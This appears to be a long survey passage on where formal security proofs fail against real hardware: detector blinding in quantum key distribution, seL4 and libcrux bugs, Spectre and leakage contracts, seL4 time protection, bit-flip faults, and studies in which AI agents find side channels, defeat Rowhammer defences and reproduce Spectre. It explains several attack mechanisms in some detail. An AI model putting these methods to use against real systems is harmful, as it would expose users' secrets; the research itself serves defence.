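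An eavesdropper, Eve, doesn't know the bases either. If she measures every photon and sends on a replacement, she guesses wrong half the time, and a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob keep will disagree. They check for such errors before using the key. Shor and Preskill proved in 2000 that if a fraction Q of the bits are wrong, Alice and Bob can still distil a secret key at a rate of

1 − 2h(Q), where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

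This stays above zero until Q reaches about 11%. The proof assumes Eve can make any measurement that quantum physics permits and has unlimited computing power.

It also assumes that Bob's equipment measures photons the way the theory describes. Commercial systems used avalanche photodiodes, which operate at such a high voltage that one photon can set off a burst of current. The electronics record a click when the current passes a threshold. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues showed in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010) that Eve can shine a steady bright light down the fibre to lower the voltage across the diode, so that single photons no longer trigger it. The detector is then "blind" (a term unrelated to the blinding that protects RSA) and works as an ordinary light meter, which clicks only when a pulse is bright enough.

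Eve measures each of Alice's photons in a random basis, then sends Bob a bright pulse encoding her result. If Bob picks the same basis as Eve, all the light reaches one detector and it clicks. If he picks the other basis, the light splits evenly between two detectors and neither clicks. This works reliably if

P_always < 2 · P_never

where P_always is the pulse power that is certain to cause a click in either detector, and P_never is a power that never causes one in either.

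Bob therefore gets a result only when his basis matches Eve's, and his result is always the same as hers. If Eve's basis differed from Alice's, so did Bob's, and Alice and Bob discard that bit. Eve knows every bit they keep and adds no errors to those bits. Bob misses half the pulses, but an honest system already loses most of its photons, so Eve can hide the loss.

Lydersen and colleagues demonstrated this control over the detectors in two commercial systems, ID Quantique's Clavis2 and MagiQ's QPN 5505, but did not steal a key from a working link. Gerhardt and colleagues did that in 2011 on an experimental system in Singapore, over 290 metres of fibre. Yuan, Dynes and Shields at Toshiba objected that properly configured detectors would not go blind. Lydersen's team replied that brighter light could also blind detectors by heating them.

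ID Quantique tried to patch its detectors by varying their sensitivity at random, so that Eve's pulses would produce the wrong number of clicks. Huang and colleagues defeated an implementation of this in 2016. *Measurement-Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution* (Lo, Curty and Qi, 2012) instead moves all the detectors to a station between Alice and Bob, which Eve may control completely. The proof then needs no assumption about detectors, but Alice and Bob still have to trust their light sources.

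Device-independent schemes drop that assumption as well. Alice and Bob treat their equipment as sealed boxes, choose between two settings at random each round, and record the outputs. From the correlations E between outputs they calculate

S = E(a₀,b₀) + E(a₀,b₁) + E(a₁,b₀) − E(a₁,b₁)

Boxes that follow any instructions fixed in advance can't get S above 2, while entangled quantum systems can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. The closer S is to that maximum, the less anyone else can know about the outputs. In 2007, Acín and colleagues proved, for a broad class of attacks, a key rate of at least

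1 − h(Q) − h((1 + √(S²/4 − 1)) / 2)

The last term falls from 1 at S = 2, where no key is left, to 0 at S = 2√2. Alice and Bob must count the rounds in which a detector stays silent, because if they discard them, blinded detectors can produce a falsely high S. Counting these rounds requires very efficient detection. In 2022, Nadlinger and colleagues at Oxford used two trapped ions about two metres apart to produce 95,628 secret bits in eight hours, or around three per second.

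Security still depends on the settings being truly random, quantum theory being right, and the boxes not secretly transmitting their outputs. Alice and Bob have replaced assumptions about how a detector works with the assumption that nothing leaves the laboratory, which is easier to state but could still be false.

### A crash in seL4 and a wrong formula in libcrux

Version 16.0.0 of the seL4 kernel, released in July 2026, fixed a flaw that also affected verified configurations. A program could keep a capability (a token granting access) to a page that was no longer mapped, and request cache maintenance on that page. On 32-bit Arm processors the kernel didn't check for this, so it faulted and crashed the whole system. The flaw was in every earlier version. Exploiting it required permission to map and unmap page tables, which seL4's two standard frameworks for building systems don't give to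 their components.

The crash came from an error in unverified code. It did not contradict the proof, because the developers list correct cache maintenance among their assumptions. The same release fixed a bug in which the kernel failed to save a register properly when switching between certain threads, so one thread could overwrite another's value. The developers also assume that context switching is correct.

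libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, had a different kind of error. Its developers had partly verified its implementation of ML-KEM, but Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reported mistakes in the specification (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen). One is in a formula for decompressing numbers. The standard computes

⌊(3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

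while the specification had 1664 in place of 2^(d−1). For d = 1 and x = 0, this gives 832 when the answer should be 0. The author had apparently copied the constant from the compression formula, where it is right. A second mistake left out a whole step of encryption.

Cryspen's shipped code was correct in both places, so these errors harmed no users. They also show that nobody had completed the proof, because correct code can't satisfy a wrong specification. The build system accepted the relevant modules without checking them. Symbolic Software found a false lemma that had gone undetected the same way, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers fit in one bit.

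Both sides have an interest here, since the companies were in an open dispute and Symbolic Software later released a library that competes with one of Cryspen's. But anyone can check the arithmetic. On the day the report appeared, Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan had written that no bugs had been found in the verified code. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) also acknowledged that errors had twice been found in the specifications of HACL*, an older verified library.

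More serious libcrux bugs were in unverified code. According to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), a fallback routine for some Arm processors passed the wrong arguments and produced incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures. In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Kobeissi of Symbolic Software reports that a byte-order (endianness) bug caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi counts thirteen flaws in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

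None of these errors was in a proof tool, but people keep finding errors in those too. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that Lean 4.33.1 accepted an invalid proof short enough to fit in a screenshot.

### Which gaps were visible in advance

| Case | Type of gap | Visible in the stated assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| ARMv7 hypervisor | Missing hardware behaviour | Yes, the model left out caches |
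| Quantum detectors | Missing hardware behaviour | Only as a general assumption that detectors work as modelled |
| SSH | Missing attacker power | Not as a listed item, but visible by comparing the model with the standard |
| libcrux formulas | Wrong specification | No, but visible by comparing the specification with the standard |
| seL4 crash | Unverified component | Yes, as "cache management" |

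For the hypervisor, the list showed that caches were missing, and Arm's manual included a warning about the one configuration that makes them inconsistent. Turning that warning into an attack still took skill, but the researchers didn't have to discover anything new about the chip.

The SSH gap was also visible on paper. The standard said that the receiver should decrypt the length early and check it, and Bellare and colleagues knew that decryption could fail in several ways. They represented all those failures with one symbol, which is a normal simplification, but it removed the differences between failures that the attacker needed. Such an assumption is harder to spot than a cache missing from the model because it is built into a definition, so a list of assumptions will include it only if the person writing the list has already noticed it.

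Only the attack on quantum key distribution depended on laboratory measurements. A sceptic could have learned from the assumption "the detector behaves as modelled" to examine the detector, but not that bright light makes it respond to light intensity instead of counting photons.

Even explicitly listing a gap in a proof does little good if nobody follows it up. An older seL4 caveats file named cache management as something the proof didn't cover, but the crash remained until this July. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited the code that the proofs leave out of verified configurations. The announcement in the seL4 Foundation's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel* thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues fixed in that release.

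## Extending proofs to cover a known channel

The Stockholm group repaired its hypervisor proof by adding caches to the model and proving one more property of the code. Researchers have done something similar for Spectre and are attempting it for timing channels in seL4. They decide what else the attacker can observe, add it to the model, and try to prove that secrets don't affect it.

### Two runs that differ only in secrets

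The property they want is called non-interference. Take two runs of a program that start with the same public data but different secrets. The program is non-interferent if the attacker observes exactly the same thing in both runs, for every such pair. If σ ≡ σ′ means that two starting states differ only in secrets, and Obs(σ) is everything the attacker observes in a run from σ, then

σ ≡ σ′ ⟹ Obs(σ) = Obs(σ′)

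seL4's confidentiality theorem applies the same idea one step at a time, with memory and registers as the observations. To extend such a theorem to a new channel, researchers add that channel to Obs and redo the proof.

To extend a proof to cover cache attacks, researchers usually assume that the attacker sees the address of every instruction the program runs and of every location it reads or writes, rather than modeling the cache in detail. If two runs match in all of these addresses, they also leave the same lines in the cache. Constant-time code is formally defined as non-interference with respect to these addresses and the inputs of any variable-time instructions.

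Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2018), in *SPECTECTOR*, extended this to transient execution. For each starting state they compare two lists of observations. The ordinary list, Ord, comes from running the program as the instruction set describes. The speculative list, Spec, also includes whatever the processor does on the wrong side of a branch before it turns back. A program satisfies speculative non-interference if

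σ ≡ σ′ and Ord(σ) = Ord(σ′) ⟹ Spec(σ) = Spec(σ′)

Their example is the familiar bounds check:

```
if (y < size)
  temp &= B[A[y] * 512];
```

Suppose that size is 16, the contents of A are public, and a secret number lies just past the end of A, where A[20] would be. The attacker chooses y = 20. Listing only the reads from the two arrays gives:

| | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | no reads | no reads |
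| Speculative list | A + 20, then B + 0 | A + 20, then B + 512 |

The ordinary lists match, so the program is constant-time, but it fails speculative non-interference because the speculative lists differ. The address of the read from B reveals the secret.

A countermeasure in the Clang compiler computes a mask of all 0s if y is in bounds and all 1s if it isn't, then combines the mask with the position in B using a bitwise OR. On the wrong path, the processor then reads the same address in B whatever the secret is. The tool Spectector proved automatically that this makes the example safe.

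Speculative non-interference rules out only the leaks that speculation adds. A program that uses a secret as an address in ordinary execution satisfies it, because its ordinary lists already differ. Cryptographic code therefore needs to be constant-time as well, which makes the ordinary lists equal. Speculative non-interference then makes the speculative lists equal too.

Chip makers don't publish how their branch predictors work, so Spectector assumes that the processor mispredicts every branch. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that a program which is safe under this assumption is safe with any predictor, provided the processor runs no further ahead than a set limit (200 instructions in their tests). They tried the tool on 15 versions of the bounds-check attack, compiled in different ways into 240 small programs. It found all the leaks that Kocher had pointed out, some subtler ones, and places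 where compilers had inserted unnecessary defences. But it only covers mispredicted branches, so it can't show that a program is safe from Spectre variant 2.

### What the processor may leak

Spectector relies on the researchers' own assumptions about what a processor leaks. A hardware–software contract turns such assumptions into a precise statement that a chip maker could commit to.

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives a simple example. A processor takes 32 cycles to divide two numbers, but only one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract that lets each division leak its divisor is correct for this processor, and so is a more exact contract that lets it leak only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract that lets it leak only the number being divided is wrong, because dividing 0 by 0 takes one cycle and dividing 0 by 42 takes 32, yet the contract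 treats the two as indistinguishable.

Let C(σ) be the list of everything the contract lets a run leak, and H(σ) what the attacker observes on the actual chip. The work then splits in two:

- The programmer proves that σ ≡ σ′ ⟹ C(σ) = C(σ′).
- The chip maker ensures that C(σ) = C(σ′) ⟹ H(σ) = H(σ′).

Together these give σ ≡ σ′ ⟹ H(σ) = H(σ′), which is non-interference on the real machine. The programmer does not need to know how the processor works internally.

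The more a contract lets the processor leak, the more the programmer has to prove. Hardware alone can't prevent every leak. As Reineke points out, a program that waits one second if a secret bit is 1 and 100 seconds if it is 0 will leak that bit on any reasonable processor.

In *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020) used contracts to compare several proposed hardware defences against Spectre. They proved that, in their model of a processor, ordinary bounds checks would be enough to make sandboxes safe with these defences. Only turning speculation off also made constant-time code safe. Most of the defences protect data that the processor reads transiently, but a cipher loads its key in the ordinary way, and transient instructions can then leak the key from a register.

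### Catching a chip that breaks its contract

Outsiders can test a commercial processor even though they can't inspect its design. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that generates short random programs and looks for pairs of inputs that should leak the same information under a given contract. It runs each program on the chip with both inputs and uses Prime+Probe to see what changed in the cache. If the results differ, the chip has leaked information that the contract doesn't allow.

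Take this program, with array1 at address 100 and array2 at address 200:

```
z = array1[x]
if (y < 10)
  z = array2[y]
```

The tool runs it with x = 10 and y = 20, then with x = 10 and y = 30. If the contract allows only the addresses of ordinary reads to leak, both runs should leak only address 110. If the processor mispredicts the branch, it also reads address 220 in one run and 230 in the other, which breaks the contract. These reads would not break a looser contract that also allows addresses on mispredicted paths to leak. Testers can therefore loosen the contract to allow for each leak they know about, then look for others.

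On Intel chips, Revizor took less than two hours on average to rediscover Spectre variant 1 and three other known transient-execution attacks. It also showed that a write can change the cache before the processor commits the instruction, contrary to an assumption behind some proposed defences.

*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) extended the tool to test the boundaries between virtual machines, kernels and ordinary programs. In 88 machine-days on six Intel and AMD processors, the tool found four new leaks and raised only two false alarms. One leak exposed a virtual machine's cached memory to another virtual machine.

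Tests like these can show that a chip violates its contract, but only a proof about the design can show that it complies. So far, researchers have managed such proofs only for fairly simple processors. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024), for example, covered a small open-source RISC-V core and a simple out-of-order processor. Reineke writes that current methods do not scale to complex commercial chips, and that even the manufacturers, who have the designs, probably couldn't apply them.

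### A processor design with a proof

In *PROSPECT*, Daniel, Bognar and colleagues (2023) designed a processor that protects constant-time code from Spectre. The programmer has to mark which memory holds secrets, write constant-time code, and write secrets to public memory only when releasing them deliberately, as with a finished ciphertext.

The processor labels every value it loads from secret memory and every result it computes from those values. While it runs ahead on a prediction, it can calculate with secret values, but it won't use one as an address, as the destination of a jump, or in an instruction whose timing depends on its inputs. In the bounds-check example, it might read the secret from A transiently, but it would not then read from B. Constant-time code never does any of these things with a secret on its correct path, so the processor holds back only instructions it would have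 discarded anyway.

In the security theorem, the attacker chooses every prediction and the order in which the processor carries out its work, and sees all public data and the address of every memory access. Two runs that differ only in secrets still look the same to this attacker.

The proof also covers kinds of prediction that commercial chips didn't yet use, such as guessing the value of data before it arrives from memory. Suppose the processor guesses that a secret value is 0 and carries on. If it keeps the work when the guess is right and discards it when the guess is wrong, the delay reveals whether the secret is 0. ProSpeCT therefore discards the work even when the guess is right.

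Daniel and colleagues added the design to an open-source RISC-V processor and measured the cost on a reprogrammable chip:

| | Original | With ProSpeCT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (lookup tables) | 16,847 | 19,728 | 17% |
| Registers | 11,913 | 12,600 | 6% |
| Slowest signal path, which limits clock speed | 30.1 ns | 30.7 ns | 2% |

Their test programs took no extra cycles when the secrets were marked precisely. Marking all of memory as secret is less work for the programmer, but it slowed the programs by 10–45%.

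The proof covers a mathematical model, not the hardware code. The researchers tested the code only by running known attacks on it, and saw no leak. Their prototype could hold just 16 instructions in its queue, far fewer than the roughly 200 that Guarnieri and colleagues took as typical, so the overhead might be different on a large processor. The prototype doesn't support interrupts, which the TONTOU attack on AMD chips relied on. The model assumes that a program's code never changes, so the proof doesn't apply to browsers and other systems that generate code as they run.

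### Time protection on seL4

ProSpeCT works only if the program that holds the secret cooperates. An operating system also has to confine programs that leak on purpose, like the Trojan that signals to a Spy through the cache. seL4's developers call their defence "time protection", and Sison describes three parts of it.

The kernel partitions whatever it can. In the large outer caches, the physical address of a piece of data determines where it can go, so the kernel can keep the Trojan and the Spy in separate parts of the cache by choosing which memory each program gets. This wastes memory on existing hardware because the number of parts is fixed and they are all the same size.

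The kernel can't partition the innermost caches and the branch predictors, because they are too small to divide and programs use overlapping addresses in them. It therefore has to flush them each time it switches between programs.

Finally, the kernel pads the switch, because the time a switch takes can depend on what the Trojan was doing and so could itself be a signal. The kernel waits until a fixed time, late enough for the slowest possible switch, before it starts the Spy. Choosing that time requires knowing how long the slowest switch takes. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, are redoing the kernel's worst-case timing analysis, and in July they were still establishing how long individual instructions can take.

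The x86 and Arm processors the group tested had no way to flush many of the inner components, and some of these couldn't be turned off either, so some channels stayed open whatever the kernel did. On x86, the kernel couldn't flush the innermost cache without flushing all the others, which is very slow.

Working with ETH Zürich, the group now has a RISC-V platform with the missing features. A single instruction, fence.t, resets all the inner components and waits until a set time. The outermost cache can be divided into parts of different sizes, and the kernel can flush each part separately. According to the project's page, *Time Protection*, fence.t has low overhead. A RISC-V task group is considering it for the standard, and the company PlanV will verify the implementation.

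The proof that seL4 uses these features correctly isn't finished. The group had published a formal definition of time protection by 2023, then paused the work when its funding ran out and restarted it in 2025. The proof avoids reasoning about clocks by using a specification that records every address the kernel touches. The main thing to prove is that these addresses all belong to the program the kernel is currently serving.

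Many of seL4's existing proofs relied on certain steps changing nothing, but with this addition those steps changed the record. According to the slides for Sison's talk *Where are we with Time Protection* (2026), the first approach left more than 685 places in those proofs broken, even after the team had repaired others. The abstract for the same talk reports that a new approach has removed the main cause. The first stages of the plan cover only programs completely isolated from each other, and proofs for programs that communicate are a later stage.

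### Withstanding a flipped bit

Fault attacks need a different kind of extension, because the attacker changes the program's state as well as observing it. The model has to allow for the fault, and the proof has to show that it doesn't help the attacker. Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, did this for a small program. (He is the Thomas Dullien of the 2015 Rowhammer attacks.)

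The program stores up to 5,000 pairs of a 32-bit password and a 32-bit secret. Anyone who sends a stored password gets the matching secret, and the program deletes the pair. An attacker who makes n guesses should have at most an n/2^32 chance of getting someone else's secret. Dullien then lets the attacker pause the program at any moment and flip any one bit in memory, except in seven cells that act as the processor's registers.

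He wrote the program in two ways. The faster version is a linked list, in which each record holds a password, a secret and a pointer to the next record. The attacker stores some password-secret pairs next to the victim's and flips a bit in a pointer so that it leads one cell too far, into the middle of a record. The program now reads one of the attacker's secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that secret, the program deletes the misaligned record, which overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends the predicted number and gets the victim's secret.

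The slower version keeps the pairs in a plain array with no pointers, so a flipped bit can only change a password or a secret. Dullien proved that such a flip barely helps the attacker. If the attacker knows the password, they could have taken out the secret and stored it again under a different password without flipping anything. If they don't know the password, they still won't know it after one bit has changed. In every case, an attacker who can't flip bits can get the same result with at most 10,000 extra messages. The flip therefore helps no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, which raises the chance of success by at most about 0.0002 percentage points.

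The drawback is that the program has to search all 5,000 entries instead of following a short list. It would also be hard to build a kernel this way, because page tables consist of addresses. And the proof allows for only one bit flip, while Rowhammer can cause several.

### Does the process converge?

If a processor satisfies its contract, no attack in a class that the contract covers will work against a program proved secure under that contract. This holds even for a better attacker, because the guarantee covers every input. A contract would also constrain new chips. If Apple had promised that a chip would leak only the addresses of reads, it could not have added the prefetcher behind GoFetch without breaking that promise, because the prefetcher also leaks the data.

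In practice, researchers have mostly found a leak in a chip already on sale and then loosened the contract to allow for it, which leaves programmers with more to prove. After Spectre, constant-time code that had passed the old checks needed new ones. Reineke adds that each existing analysis tool has a particular contract built in, so someone has to adapt the tools too. New chips then bring new optimisations. Daniel and colleagues give the example of AMD's Zen 3, which introduced a new way of predicting data that software defences then had to take into account. I see no reason for this cycle to end while chipmakers can add such features without promising anything about leaks.

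A contract can also be incomplete because it leaves out something the attacker can measure. ProSpeCT's model doesn't include power use, so its theorem doesn't rule out an attack like Hertzbleed. Researchers can add power to a contract. According to Reineke, one group has proved such a contract for Ibex, a small RISC-V core. But they knew to include power because others had already used it in attacks.

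Arm and Intel now offer instructions whose timing doesn't depend on their data, which is the closest thing to a contract on commercial chips. These guarantees don't rule out leaks through speculation, and Reineke says nobody has yet worked out how to express them precisely as contracts. Cost is part of the problem. Oleksenko and colleagues note in a 2025 paper that some known leaks remain unpatched because a fix would be expensive and the risk seems low. A chip maker that competes on speed and price has similar reasons to avoid adding 17% more logic.

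The process could converge if a processor's maker settled the contract first and then built the chip to satisfy it. Reineke lists how to do this for a complex, fast processor as one of the field's open problems.

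## How new attack classes are found, by people and by AI systems

Few processors come with a leakage contract, so researchers can usually extend a proof to a new channel only after someone has found and disclosed it. In three well-documented cases, publication came seven months to four decades after the first discovery.

### How long finders kept their discoveries private

During the Second World War, the US military encrypted some teleprinter messages by mixing them with a random key tape that it used only once. Claude Shannon later proved that an eavesdropper who sees only the encrypted text learns nothing about such a message except its length. In 1943, engineers at Bell Labs noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope across the laboratory each time a mixing machine advanced by one character. They could read the original message from the spikes.

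According to an NSA history declassified in 2007, the Army's Signal Corps doubted that this mattered in practice, so the engineers set up their equipment across a New York street from one of its code rooms, about 80 feet away. They recorded for an hour, and a few hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

Forty-two years later, the public learned how serious such leaks were when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck reconstructed a computer screen's picture from its radio emissions. Rival governments probably knew much sooner. According to NSA lecture notes, Soviet standards from 1954 limited radio interference from teleprinters much more strictly than from industrial motors, which suggests that Soviet engineers knew what the emissions revealed. US interest faded after the war, and in 1951 the CIA rediscovered the same leak in the same machine.

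Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years. An attacker using it encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for differences between the ciphertexts that occur more often than chance would predict, which reveal bits of the key. IBM's designers and the NSA both knew the method by 1974, when IBM was working on the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The designers strengthened DES against it and agreed with the NSA not to explain why.

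Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. Their best attack on the full DES needed 2^47 chosen messages, too many to be practical, but the method easily broke other ciphers, such as Japan's FEAL. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that his team had already known about the method. It stayed secret partly because few people outside governments worked on breaking ciphers in the 1970s. But IBM and the NSA were apparently unprepared for linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993 and which needs fewer messages to break DES.

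Spectre and Meltdown went unnoticed for much longer, and then several teams found them at almost the same time. Most Intel processors made since 1995 were vulnerable to Meltdown. Jann Horn of Google reported both attacks to chip makers in June 2017. Kocher and his collaborators found Spectre independently, and by December a team at Graz University of Technology and another at the German company Cyberus Technology had each found Meltdown.

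The teams worked separately but had seen many of the same clues. Researchers had already published timing attacks that revealed where the kernel was in memory. In July 2017, Anders Fogh described a failed attempt to read kernel memory through transient execution, which he thought was still worth pursuing. The Graz team had written KAISER to stop the earlier timing attacks. Wired reported in January 2018 that the team became suspicious when large companies hurried to adopt it. Others drew similar conclusions from the Linux patches, and the companies disclosed the attacks six days earlier than planned.

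These cases suggest that someone who finds an attack class can keep it secret for decades if few others are searching in the same area, but only for months once public research gets close. Three cases are weak evidence, though, and they include only secrets that came out. Nobody can rule out that an intelligence agency knew about Spectre before 2017.

Researchers may also have to wait to publish while vendors prepare fixes. A 2025 conference accepted the paper by Oleksenko and colleagues on leaks between virtual machines, but an embargo delayed its publication there until May 2026.

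### Searching by machine

In an automated search, a generator produces inputs, a detector flags any that cause unexpected leakage, and a person works out the cause. The generator can be crude, because a computer can try millions of inputs. The detector is harder to design, since it has to recognise a leak that nobody has described yet.

Many detectors look for a particular secret, sometimes only after it has leaked through a particular side channel. Random programs rarely leak such a secret, so researchers narrow the search with templates of known vulnerabilities. *Phantom Trails*, by de Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues, warns that this may overfit a tool to the flaws its designers already knew. The team's own tool looks for the root cause of a leak, but it works on a processor's design before manufacture, and outsiders seldom have that design.

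Daniel Weber and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre, built *TREVEX* (2026), a tool that tests finished chips for data that moves transiently from one program to another. It needs neither the chip's design nor a contract. One of the colleagues, Michael Schwarz, had been on the Graz team that found Meltdown.

SecWest's *TREVEX and VVI* (2026) describes a test that runs an attacker and a victim on the same processor core. Both execute the same or similar instructions, so that any hidden buffers those instructions use fill with the victim's data. An instruction should produce only one result, so if the cache shows traces of two, the processor has briefly used a value from somewhere else. The team ran 14,000 instructions in 100 test cases each and repeated every case 100 times, for a total of 140 million executions and 25 hours per chip. They tested 20 processor designs from Intel,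 AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin.

Their most original finding, FP-DSS, affects AMD's Zen and Zen+ processors. The circuit that divides floating-point numbers keeps some data from earlier divisions, and transient instructions can read it. The team showed that an ordinary program, or even a malicious website, could use this to leak data from elsewhere on the machine, including the operating system. AMD (2026) gave the flaw a severity score of only 2.0 out of 10, because the leaked data is limited and privileged code seldom uses floating-point operations.

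TREVEX also found a new way to trigger floating-point value injection (FPVI), an attack from 2021. When a calculation needs special handling, the processor may briefly pass a wrong value to later instructions. The 2021 attack used denormal inputs, numbers so close to zero that the processor stores them in a special format. The new version uses normal numbers whose product is too small to represent. The team first reported this as a new vulnerability, but AMD (2026) replied that the 2021 description already covered it and that the existing advice still applied.

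*Trevex*, CISPA's page for the tool, uses "novel" for entirely new findings, new variants, and known flaws on chips where nobody had reported them. Its list includes FPVI on Zhaoxin processors. TREVEX also rediscovered the original Meltdown and several later attacks, including Downfall, which it was the first tool of its kind to detect.

The number of known flaws this one detector found suggests that it is fairly general, although its designers drew on earlier attacks to build it. But it detects only traces in the cache, so however long it ran, it would miss a change in the processor's clock frequency, as in Hertzbleed, or a flipped bit in a neighbouring row of memory.

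### Agents against secret memory defences

Memory makers keep the details of their Rowhammer defences secret, partly to make attacks harder. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested whether this secrecy still helps against AI agents, which can plan experiments, run them and adjust to the results. They gave agents seven "underprovisioned" defences, each with too few resources to withstand every attack, and either full, partial or no information about the design.

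The agents had to find patterns of memory accesses that flipped bits, triggered as many protective refreshes as possible, or stalled the memory controller for as long as possible. They succeeded at every level of secrecy. This is good evidence against relying on secrecy, but it doesn't show that agents can defeat a sound defence, because the researchers chose designs with weaknesses.

Keeping the defences secret had also failed before anyone used AI agents against them. In *BLACKSMITH*, Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 devices they tested. They had no documentation of the defences, and searched for patterns that hammered some rows more often than others. Secrecy probably delayed attacks on DDR5, because the Phoenix team had to reverse-engineer the trackers first. AI agents may now be able to do much of that reverse-engineering.

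Publishing a design lets outsiders check it. Microsoft had described Sigries, the Rowhammer defence in its Azure Cobalt 200 server processor, in more detail than any company had given for a defence in production. In August, Taneja and Qureshi (2026) calculated in *From Fleet to Lab* that Sigries was far weaker than Microsoft believed. They did the analysis without AI agents.

Sigries divides each memory bank into regions and normally counts activations of each region's busiest rows. If too many rows are busy, it switches that region to random refreshes, as in PARA, and later switches back. Suppose cells flip after 3,000 activations. Counting lets a row reach 1,500 before the defence acts, and random refreshing makes it very unlikely that a row gets past 3,000. Each method is safe if every row starts from zero. But a row might receive 2,500 activations under random refreshing and another 1,500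 after the switch back to counting, for a total of 4,000 without a protective refresh.

Microsoft had considered that switch safe. It knew that the opposite switch, from counting to random refreshing, left rows exposed, and it limited the exposure to about one hour a year per region. But an attacker can move from region to region. Taneja and Qureshi estimate that the processor has 6,144 of them, enough for the attacker to find one exposed during about 70% of the 32-millisecond refresh periods. An attack on an exposed region has about a 4.2% chance of success per period, so the average time to a failure is

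0.032 seconds / (0.70 × 0.042) ≈ 1.1 seconds

compared with 13 years for random refreshing alone. This startling number comes from the switch that Microsoft already knew was risky, not from the one it had considered safe.

Taneja and Qureshi did not flip bits on a real Cobalt processor, and they had to estimate settings that Microsoft hadn't published. They also propose a rival design, FiRM, in which the two methods share one limit on activations. But the result doesn't depend much on one of their main guesses, how long random refreshing lasts after each switch. If it lasted ten times as long, the average time to failure would still be only about ten seconds.

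They classify attackers by how much they know and whether they adapt:

| | Uses fixed patterns | Adapts to results |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the defence | Repeats a few standard patterns, with nothing to gain | Searches until something works, as TRRespass and Blacksmith did |
| Knows the design | Works out the worst pattern in advance | Starts from that pattern and adjusts it to conditions on the machine |

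Like TRRespass and Blacksmith, some of Microsoft's agents attacked defences without design information. The agents' success didn't depend on how much they knew about the design, so adapting may matter more than inside knowledge, at least against weak defences. Software can also automate the work of an attacker who knows the design, as Qu and Saileshwar showed with a model checker.

### Agents on phones and processors

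An iPhone app can't see what other apps are doing, but it can read figures for the whole device, including memory and network use. Earlier researchers had combined these figures to infer which app a person was using, and Apple had responded by making some of them less precise or updating them less often.

In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read system documentation and suggest measurements that might reveal a user's activity. A verifier rejected suggestions that contradicted the documentation, needed access an ordinary app doesn't have, or failed to distinguish between activities in a short test. This produced 39 previously unreported measurements from 24 system interfaces.

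With these and the known measurements, the system was 98.1% accurate at identifying which of 100 apps was open and 96.7% accurate at identifying which of 100 websites the user was visiting. The best earlier methods were 4 and 3 percentage points less accurate, respectively. Without the known measurements, the system still reached 95.0% and 90.1%, so blocking only those would have given little protection.

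Most of these tests used old versions of iOS. On iOS 26.4.2, accuracy was 96.5% for websites and 82.0% for apps, although the app test was much smaller. The attacker also has to get the user to install a malicious app and let it run in the background. Xu and colleagues reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026, and Apple was still investigating when they wrote the paper.

The system also chose some of its own targets. An agent explored popular apps and picked out activities people might want to keep private, such as planning a trip or tracking their health. In earlier studies, researchers had usually chosen the targets.

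Other agents study the processor itself. In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents remote access to processors and set them 26 tasks about features relevant to Spectre, such as finding how many return addresses the predictor can store. On the XuanTie C910, a commercial RISC-V chip, the researchers could check the answers to 16 tasks. The agents were right in 81.3% of attempts at these and solved 15 of them at least once in five tries. On a simulated processor with hidden settings, they were right in 83% of attempts and solved all 20 tasks at least once.

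Lyu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash, which is not among the strongest models of 2026. Its main weakness, which human scientists share, was that it sometimes settled on an explanation without running the controls that would rule out the alternatives. They therefore made the agents record their predictions before each experiment, and used software to check the raw measurements against those predictions before an agent could draw a conclusion.

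Reproducing a known attack is another test of what agents can do. In Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026), in *uGen*, the best success rates were 100% for Spectre variant 1, with Claude Sonnet 4, and 80% for Prime+Probe, with Qwen3-Coder. One working demonstration cost $1.25 and took less than four minutes. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using Qwen3-Coder to reproduce Spectre on an Arm processor:

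| Set-up | Successful runs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One agent with specialised measurement tools | 0 |
| The same agent with reference documents | 5 |
| Separate programmer and reviewer with the documents, but no specialised tools | 1 |
| Separate programmer and reviewer with the documents and the tools | 7 |

A run counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the secret bytes. The agent working alone often attributed its failures to noise or the processor's defences when its own code was wrong. The reference documents drew on working examples of the attacks, so these results provide little evidence of whether an agent could discover an attack itself. The three models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably need less help.

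### Weaknesses in the mathematics

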